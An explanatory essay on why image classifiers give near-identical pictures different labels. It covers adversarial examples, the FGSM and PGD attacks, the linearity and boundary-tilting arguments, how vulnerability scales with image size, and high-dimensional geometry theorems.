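# Why neural networks give near-identical images different labels, and why the reasons are hard to recover

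## How an image classifier assigns a label, and what it means for the label to flip

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone with access to the network can usually take a photograph it labels correctly and compute a second picture that looks the same to a person and gets a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the second picture an adversarial example.

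### From pixel values to a label

A photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue brightness value, so the list contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Software then rescales the values, typically to a range of 0 to 1.

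The network transforms this list in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple fixed function to the results, such as replacing every negative number with zero. AlexNet, which made the approach famous in 2012, is a typical example. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 60 million weights. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide the same small sets of weights across the whole picture. In the three layers that follow, every output depends on every number in the layer before. The last layer produces 1,000 numbers, one score for each category.

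These scores are the logits, and the category with the highest logit becomes the label. A formula called softmax converts the logits into percentages that add up to 100, and papers report the label's percentage as the network's "confidence". This confidence is a rescaled score, so a network with 99% confidence is not necessarily right 99 times in 100.

The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. If "panda" scores 9.1 and "gibbon" scores 8.8, the margin is 0.3, and any change to the picture that raises the gibbon score relative to the panda score by more than 0.3 flips the label. The pictures at which two categories tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. The input gradient, a list of 150,528 slopes giving how fast a score rises or falls as each pixel value changes, is used to find which changes move a picture towards that boundary. A feature is a property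 of the input that the network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. Researchers often model it as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers inside a layer.

Training sets the weights by running labelled images through the network, computing a loss (a number that is large when the correct category gets a low percentage), and adjusting every weight slightly so that the average loss falls. This is repeated many times. Testing then counts the errors on images not used in training. Both steps evaluate the network only on the sample images and don't directly check the nearly identical images around them. If each of the 150,528 values may move by up to four brightness steps either way, a single photograph can have 9^150,528 neighbours, a number with more than 143,000 digits, whereas AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images.

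Soon after the first results appeared, the statistician Cosma Shalizi offered a speculative explanation in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). He suggested that a finite sample leaves big gaps around every image in it, so training that rewards success on the sample does nothing to keep the label steady over tiny distances. On this view, the network is working as designed. The argument explains why nothing in training prevents a flip, but not why flips are so easy to find. A network could also have given sensible labels to the images in the gaps, and its success on new photographs shows that it does so for some of them.

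### Measuring a small change

Calling two pictures "nearly the same" requires a measure of distance, and researchers mostly use two. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm an experiment allows.

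A typical ℓ∞ budget for photographs is 4/255. Each value may move by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, about 1.6% of the full range, but all 150,528 values may move at once. Moving them all by the maximum gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. Changing only 37 values from fully dark to fully bright gives the same length. A Euclidean budget of that size can therefore also allow a few glaring dots, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only faint changes, even if they cover the whole picture. A result under one budget doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

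*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks built to resist small changes to their input, limits the size of a perturbation, ε, to 4/255 for ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation succeeds if it stays within the limit and the highest logit no longer belongs to the correct category. The test doesn't ask people to judge each perturbed picture. Researchers instead choose ε beforehand so that the true label should stay the same for every picture within the limit.

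An adversarial example is an input changed within a small set limit so that the network's label changes but a person's would not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise describes an altered image that people still recognise as a member of its original class. The definition requires the person's label to stay the same because if an edit turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, the network should change its label.

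The size of an acceptable budget therefore depends on the pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) let every pixel change by a quarter of the full range in experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That would badly distort a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. Benchmarks use the budget as a substitute for having people check each perturbed picture. The substitute is imperfect, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

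Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest perturbation tried within the budget. Computing the true worst case is intractable in general, so researchers search for damaging perturbations with procedures called attacks. A better attack can only lower the measured figure, and an unsuitable one makes a network look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the budget allows leaving the image unchanged.

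The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on correctly labeled images that have been perturbed to raise its error. It helps, but many images remain vulnerable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 30 ImageNet networks trained this way averaged 73% ordinary accuracy and 47% robust accuracy at 4/255. So for roughly a quarter of the test images, a change of at most four brightness steps per pixel turns a correct label into a wrong one.

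A perturbation made for one network transfers if it also changes the label another network assigns. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, compute perturbations on it and use them against a system whose weights are secret. Transfer also suggests that the networks' errors have some shared cause, because a perturbation that relied on the quirks of one network should have little effect on another.

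### The discovery, 2013–2014

The idea that a small edit can defeat a classifier is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004, which showed that such edits can defeat linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to search for the edits. Szegedy's group worked on deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

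Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give a picture a label of their own choosing. That problem is hard to solve directly. They solved an easier one in its place, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as follows:

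minimise c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and l the label the experimenter wants. The first term grows as x′ moves away from x. The second shrinks as the network's score for l rises relative to the other scores. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the method repeats the minimisation with different values of c to find the closest x′ that still gets the label l. For a deep network the search can miss the true minimum, so the distances it finds are upper bounds on the smallest change that works.

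The method altered photographs of unrelated subjects, including a dog, so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich", although they looked unchanged to the eye. Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the displayed examples at random, with no selection afterwards, which matters because the claim rests heavily on pictures.

Their transfer experiment was more surprising. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tested those networks on digits perturbed to fool a network trained on the other half. The perturbed digits caused error rates of 5–8%. Amplifying the perturbations raised the rates to 22–50%, whereas random noise of the same size caused error rates of only 2–3%. The unamplified effect is modest and doesn't show that one network's adversarial examples automatically fool all the others. But the comparison with noise shows that networks with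 no training images in common were vulnerable to some of the same specific patterns, not just to the size of the change.

The best-known example came a year later. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a network called GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, with every input value moved by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever the gradient indicated would raise the network's error. The amount was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. They applied it to the network's inputs, which are more finely graded than 8-bit values, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that it is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

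Goodfellow and colleagues report that GoogLeNet labelled the original image "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. Because these percentages come from a softmax, they put limits on the gap between the two labels' logits. Before the change, "gibbon" had at most the remaining 42.3%, so its logit was at least 0.3 below that of "panda". Afterwards it was at least 4.9 above. A change that no viewer could see therefore shifted the gap by more than 5, when a shift of 0.3 might have been enough to flip the label.

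When the network was given only the pattern of changes, it assigned the label "nematode" with a confidence of 8.2%, so the pattern didn't contain a gibbon that the network could recognise.

One panda image is little evidence of how common the failure is, but the same paper also reports broader tests. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of its range, a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

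### What would count as the reason

Someone who asks why the network labelled the second picture "gibbon" might want any of three things.

The full trace of the computation consists of every multiplication and addition between the pixel values and the winning logit. Anyone who has the weights can record it, and it leaves nothing out. People still call these networks opaque because the trace is very long, running through 60 million weights in AlexNet, and covers only one picture. To learn what the network will do with the next picture, one has to run it again.

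The question may also be which parts of the image led to the label. Szegedy and colleagues mention methods that identify these parts for correct classifications, and for many ordinary photographs an answer such as "the animal, not the bamboo behind it" is informative. But the two copies of the panda picture contain the same ears, fur and eye patches. They differ by one tiny step per value across the whole picture, so pointing to a region does not distinguish the copy labelled "panda" from the one labelled "gibbon".

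People probably most often want a criterion, meaning a rule that a person can apply and that predicts how the network will label other images too. "Black patches around the eyes on a white face" has the right form, but it is wrong for GoogLeNet because the altered copy satisfies it and gets another label. A criterion is much harder to find than the parts responsible for a label, which are already difficult to identify, and a complete trace of the computation does not supply one.

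A small experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that the size of neural networks only partly explains why their labels flip and why the reasons are hard to recover. They trained one of the simplest possible classifiers, with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the digits. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. Every weight in this classifier is visible, the whole set can be printed as a picture, and each pixel's exact contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Yet the researchers note that the pattern of signs is not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. The weighted sum determines the label the classifier gives each image, and a person could compute it by hand, but it does not describe the visual features the classifier uses to tell the digits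 apart.

If larger networks built their decisions out of features that people recognise, one could read the criterion for a label off those features. A common way to look for such features is to collect the images that most strongly activate a single unit in the network and see what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that these images seemed to share a theme, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. This suggested that meaning belongs to the layer's activity as a whole and that single units are not special in this respect. Shalizi doubted whether the test could support even that conclusion, because people are very good at finding themes in collections that have none. He wanted to know how much meaning they would read into a set of training images picked at random.

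## How many small pixel changes add up to a different label

A change of one brightness step is too faint to see, but a photograph holds 150,528 values, and the network adds up the effects of changing all of them. If every change pushes a score in the same direction, the total can exceed the margin and change the label. The input gradient gives the direction in which to change each value.

### The best change under a per-pixel limit

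Take a picture for which "panda" scores 9.1 and "gibbon" 8.8, and let s(x) be the gibbon logit minus the panda logit. The gap s starts at −0.3, and the label flips when s rises above zero. Let g be the input gradient of s, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the gap rises as value number i increases, and let δ be the list of changes to the picture. For a small δ,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ = s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

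This is the first-order approximation. It treats each slope as constant over the whole change.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately: no δᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction. An attacker can therefore choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size, so the best change is

δ = ε · sign(g)

Each value then adds ε|gᵢ| to the gap, so the total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, written ε‖g‖₁. A value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because the budget limits each value separately.

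Under a Euclidean limit, changing one value more leaves less room to change the others, so the best change is larger for values with steeper gradients. It is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and it raises the gap by ε‖g‖₂. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives both rules from the proposition that the largest first-order rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, where the dual is taken of the norm that limits the change.

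### A worked example

Suppose the gap is exactly linear, with one weight per value, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Let ε be 1/255, a single brightness step. If every value moves one step in the direction of its weight's sign, the gap rises by

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

That takes the gap from −0.3 to +0.29, and the label becomes "gibbon". If every value moves one step up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the gap typically moves by

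√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The two pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the aligned change is 388 times as effective. That factor is the square root of the number of values. For random noise to produce a typical shift of 0.3, each value would have to move by about 197 of the 255 brightness steps, which would wreck the picture, and the shift would go the wrong way half of the time.

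The signs of the changes don't all have to match the signs of the weights. If three-quarters match, the gap still rises by half of 0.59, which is almost enough to close the margin. Random signs match about 50% of the time, and with this many values the share rarely differs from 50% by more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

A weight of 0.001 is modest for a real network. In the panda picture that GoogLeNet relabelled, changing each value by one brightness step moved the gap by more than 5, so the slopes must average at least 0.008 in size.

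Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of the square-root rule. For a linear classifier with d inputs, the distance to the decision boundary in a random direction is, with high probability, about √d times the shortest distance, up to a constant factor. The rule extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and they report that trained deep networks follow it closely. If the search for the best change is limited to m randomly chosen directions, the factor becomes √(d/m). With a random 1% of the directions, the required change is only 10 times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large photograph. An attacker can therefore change the label with a fairly small change even without access to most of the gradient.

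The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy images gives little protection. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the changes the attack could make to each pixel. Aligned changes still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise almost never contains the aligned pattern, so the network doesn't learn to resist it.

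### One step or many

In practice researchers usually apply the sign rule to the loss that training minimises. The gradient of the loss is a mixture of the gap gradients for all the rival categories, each weighted by the rival's current percentage, so a single gradient serves for all the wrong labels together. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

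Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives all 150,528 slopes. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixels and chooses between two labels, no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

A deep network's slopes change as the picture changes, so a direction that was best at the start may be poor halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

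xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, for example, a value may increase for four steps and stay there, or increase for two and then decrease because its slope has changed sign. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and run the procedure several times.

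In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that PGD rarely misses a much more damaging change that another gradient method would find. But the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. A single photograph therefore has many unrelated perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction that FGSM would never take. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

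### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". If a linear score has n inputs and weights with an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. When adversarial examples were first found, many researchers had suspected instead that deep networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong labels scattered between the training images.

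Designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear networks are easier to train. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is linear on either side of zero. When a network uses S-shaped functions instead, engineers tune it to stay mostly on the straight middle part of the S.

FGSM's success supported the argument, since a method that assumes linearity should fail on a network that is far from linear. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it fooled a wide variety of networks. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network mislabelled 87% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97%. A classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular stored points, is far from linear and resisted better. It mislabelled 55% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. The researchers also plotted all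 ten logits for a handwritten 4 as they increased the size of the change. The logits rose and fell in long straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of sizes, whereas the labels would have flickered if the misclassified images lay in scattered pockets.

The argument also offers an explanation for transfer. A perturbation raises another network's loss if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with that network's loss gradient. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation made for one will partly align with the others' gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits perturbed to fool a deep network. When a simple linear classifier also got such a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 85% of the time, compared with 54% for a classifier built from radial basis functions. They added that their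 hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

### Why dimension and linearity are not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument leaves out the score of the unperturbed image, which is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, that score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the score stays constant.

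Researchers tested whether having more pixels makes a classifier more fragile. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers mislabeled 2.7% of the digits. Making them mislabel 99% took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, both perturbations come to about 0.16 of the brightness range, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier more fragile.

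They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Changing a black image along the classifier's gradient turns the right half grey at the decision boundary and then white, so by the time the classifier changes its label, a person would too.

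The worked example above, which assumed a margin of 0.3, shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose instead that each of the 150,528 values stood half the brightness range from the boundary, on the side its weight favours, as in the black-and-white problem. The margin would be 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 75, and an aligned change of 0.59 would be negligible. With the same weights, a margin of 0.3 means that the contributions for and against the label almost cancel on the original picture. The linearity argument depends on this near-cancellation but does not explain it.

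Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible combinations of pixel values. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern varies little between photographs. A classifier can therefore give this pattern a large weight with almost no effect on how it labels ordinary pictures. The large weight tilts the decision boundary so that it lies very close to the data and nearly parallel to it. Deliberately adding a small amount of the checkerboard pattern then moves a picture across the boundary and changes its label.

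They calculated the effect of tilting the boundary when the data's variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Turning the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so an accuracy test would barely detect the difference. Their formulas imply that the same turn shrinks the typical distance from an image to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

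Unlike the linearity argument alone, this account can identify which linear classifiers are fragile. In experiments with linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin found that the boundary tilted strongly when training penalized large weights too weakly, and they regarded this tilting as a form of overfitting. But their mathematics covers only flat boundaries, and applying it to deep networks is an analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the analogy with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. Sensitive directions may also come from overlap between the features that a network represents internally.

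Tanay and Griffin also disputed the comparison between digit classifiers and photograph classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues had said that the weight pattern separating 3s from 7s was not recognisable, but to Tanay and Griffin it looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. The changes needed to fool that classifier are also easy to see, whereas a faint, fine-grained pattern that resembles noise is enough to change GoogLeNet's label. On this reading, the digit experiment does little to explain the panda result.

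### Slopes that change along the way

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of images into regions within which all the slopes are constant. Their algorithm finds every region a straight line passes through. If a network is as linear as the argument assumes, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region, but the line between them crossed many. On MNIST, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

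The number of regions matters because the slopes differ between them. The slopes along the path differed from those at the original image by more than 250% on average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the argument's basic assumption.

That conclusion is right about strict linearity, but the label depends on less than the full list of slopes. The exact change in the gap is the average, along the path from x to x + δ, of the dot product between the gradient and δ:

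s(x + δ) − s(x) = ∫₀¹ g(x + tδ) · δ dt

Individual slopes can change sharply while the sum over 150,528 values still favours the new label. FGSM succeeds whenever that sum stays large enough, even if the first-order formula predicts its size badly. The formula also shows what PGD gains by recomputing the gradient. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts the advantage of repeated attacks as evidence against the linear theory. It is evidence against the strict version, because in a truly linear network the first step would already be the best one.

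Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist perturbations crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to require less linear models, but these networks were more linear than ordinary ones. A linear score is vulnerable to small pixel changes only when the absolute values of its slopes have a large sum compared with the margin.

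### How the sum grows with the size of the image

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how large that sum should be. Before training, standard practice gives each weight a random value with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps the numbers in the network from exploding or dying out as they pass through the layers. For a single unit connected to every pixel, the output then stays at about the same size however large the image is. An aligned change, however, moves the output by about

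ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

Both sides of the earlier dispute assumed that the weights' size is fixed, which the calculation corrects. This assumption led Goodfellow and colleagues to predict growth in proportion to n, and Tanay and Griffin also used it when they argued that the ratio stays constant. When the weights shrink in the usual way and have random signs, the contributions to the original score largely cancel, a premise the linearity argument lacked. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for untrained ReLU networks with many layers, and found that it hardly depends on the architecture.

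They then tested trained networks, enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels and training separate networks for each size. The sum of absolute slopes still rose in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with it, although accuracy did not change. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in a variety of ways, the average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was. This is the best evidence that the first-order sum accounts for much of the failure in trained networks, even if the slopes change as the pixels do.

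This result is compatible with the one for the enlarged digits, despite appearing to conflict with it, because the classifiers differed. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier whose weights resembled the difference between two digits, so the pixels' contributions to its output added up on the original image as well as on the perturbation. The convolutional networks' slopes stayed closer to their initial random pattern.

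Higher-resolution photographs contain more detail, but copying pixels enlarges an image without adding any. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank detailed pictures to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They used three collections (vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and synthetic pictures sorted by the generator that made them) and trained 192 networks, some with defences. For each size, they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to make it mislabel 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

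Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side reduced this mean squared change about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the synthetic ones. The typical change to a single value is the square root of that, so it fell by a factor of about 2.4 for food and more than 4 for synthetic pictures. If vulnerability grew with the square root of the number of pixels, the factor would be 6.25. The direction agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and the smaller size fits their finding that adversarial training weakens the trend, since most of the networks compared here had been trained that way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. It may be the networks' architecture, the data or high-dimensional geometry. Some theorems about high-dimensional geometry apply to every possible classifier.

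### A theorem about untrained networks

Random weights alone are enough to give most networks of certain kinds adversarial examples, before any training. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks in which every unit connects to the whole previous layer and each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to find them in a shallow network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions, the fixed functions that a network applies after each weighted sum. As the number of inputs grows, the probability of flipping the label tends to one, while the size of the change relative to the input tends to zero.

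Most image classifiers are convolutional, and the proofs for convolutional networks came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist, but at a greater distance from the input than necessary and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that they exist at the shorter distance and gave a method for finding them.

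Their network returns one number, h(x), and its sign decides between two labels. The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability when the weights are random:

1. The output is small: |h(x)| is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. At every point within a distance of 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

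By the second and third facts, the gradient has a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere in that neighbourhood. Suppose h(x) is positive, and follow the gradient downhill along a path of length 2a/C. The output falls by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

It started at most at a, so it is now negative and the label has flipped. The full proof replaces the curved path with one straight gradient step and shows that this step succeeds with probability at least 95%.

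The third fact is the hardest to prove. It holds because the output of a large network depends only slightly on each number inside it, so a short move in the input cannot change the gradient much. The constants a and C don't depend on the size of the image, but the image's Euclidean length grows in proportion to the square root of the number of values, so the required change becomes a smaller fraction of that length as images get larger. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a linear score with random weights needs a change of that order.

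The theorem applies only when the number of layers stays constant as the image grows and the layers do not widen much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although the paper conjectures that similar ideas would cover it.

The result is also asymptotic, so it applies to sufficiently large networks and gives no useful figure for a real one. With the constants in the proof, a network with five convolutional layers has a guaranteed step length of at least about 1.5 million, even under the most favourable assumptions. A picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388. No attempt was made to find tight constants, so the true distance may be far shorter, but the theorem does not show that a change to any actual photograph would be invisible.

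Most importantly, the theorem applies to networks with untrained weights. A random network's labels are meaningless, so a changed label is not an error, and the theorem doesn't explain how a network can label new photographs accurately but change those labels after small changes to the pixels. Training could in principle reduce the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggested that away from its training images, a trained network may return towards the large gradients it started with.

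## Whether errors close to every image are unavoidable in high dimensions

Steep slopes and random weights are properties of particular networks, but several theorems from 2018 cover every possible classifier. They imply that, in a space with enough dimensions, nearly every point lies close to an error or a decision boundary, however well the classifier is trained. If the theorems applied to photographs, no training method could remove adversarial examples. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space.

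### Concentration of measure

If a point's 150,528 coordinates are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its squared distance from the centre is a sum of 150,528 squares that average 1. The distance is therefore almost always close to √150,528, or about 388. Along any single direction, however, the point's position is one standard Gaussian value, so it is typically only about 1 unit from the centre. Any given flat surface that passes near the centre is therefore close to most such points, even though the points are far from the centre.

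Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of these points, and the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). A standard Gaussian value has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33, so the boundary lies 2.33 units from the centre. Half of all points are then within 2.33 units of an error, and 99% are within 4.65 units. These distances are 0.6% and 1.2% of the typical length of 388.

In general, if the error rate is α, the share of points within a distance ε of an error is

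Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. More dimensions make the points longer, so the same distance becomes a smaller fraction of their length.

A half-space is also the shape that keeps errors furthest from typical points. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other region with the same probability has fewer points within a distance ε of it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) starts from this inequality. The only way to keep errors further from typical points is to make fewer of them, and even then the distance grows slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million moves the boundary only from 2.33 to 4.75 units from the centre.

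### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where they knew the correct label for every possible point. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and is labelled by its sphere. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

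They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with 90 dimensions or fewer, the search found no errors.

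For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10, and a rate of one in 10 million gives only 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks, some with two layers of weights and others with 29 million weights in many layers. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the errors were nearly as far away as the bound allowed, so a better-shaped boundary would have helped little.

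The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. A network that squares the numbers in its hidden layer learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of points. To explain why adversarial examples exist on the spheres, then, we have to explain why a network makes any errors.

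The bound explains less about real data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and is an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away.

### A theorem that includes perfect classifiers

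Even a perfect classifier has decision boundaries, and most points may lie close to one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved this for images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in a high-dimensional cube. The theorem has two assumptions about a class of images:

- The classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube.
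- The class's probability density never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 would mean that its images fill the whole cube evenly.

A random image from the class is then either already mislabelled or within a Euclidean distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent here includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The proof starts from the points that get other labels, which fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of them fill nearly all of it. Only images in the remaining volume are safe, so the safe share of the class's images is at most U times that volume.

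If a class filled half of the cube evenly, U would be 2, and a change of length 1 would be enough to cause an error on at least 98.6% of its images. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of that length spread evenly is about two-thirds of a brightness step per value.

But photographs occupy only a thin part of the cube, so U can be very large. Shafahi and colleagues showed the effect of this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier becomes b times as long. The image also becomes b times as long, so the extra dimensions don't change the theoretical limit relative to the image's length.

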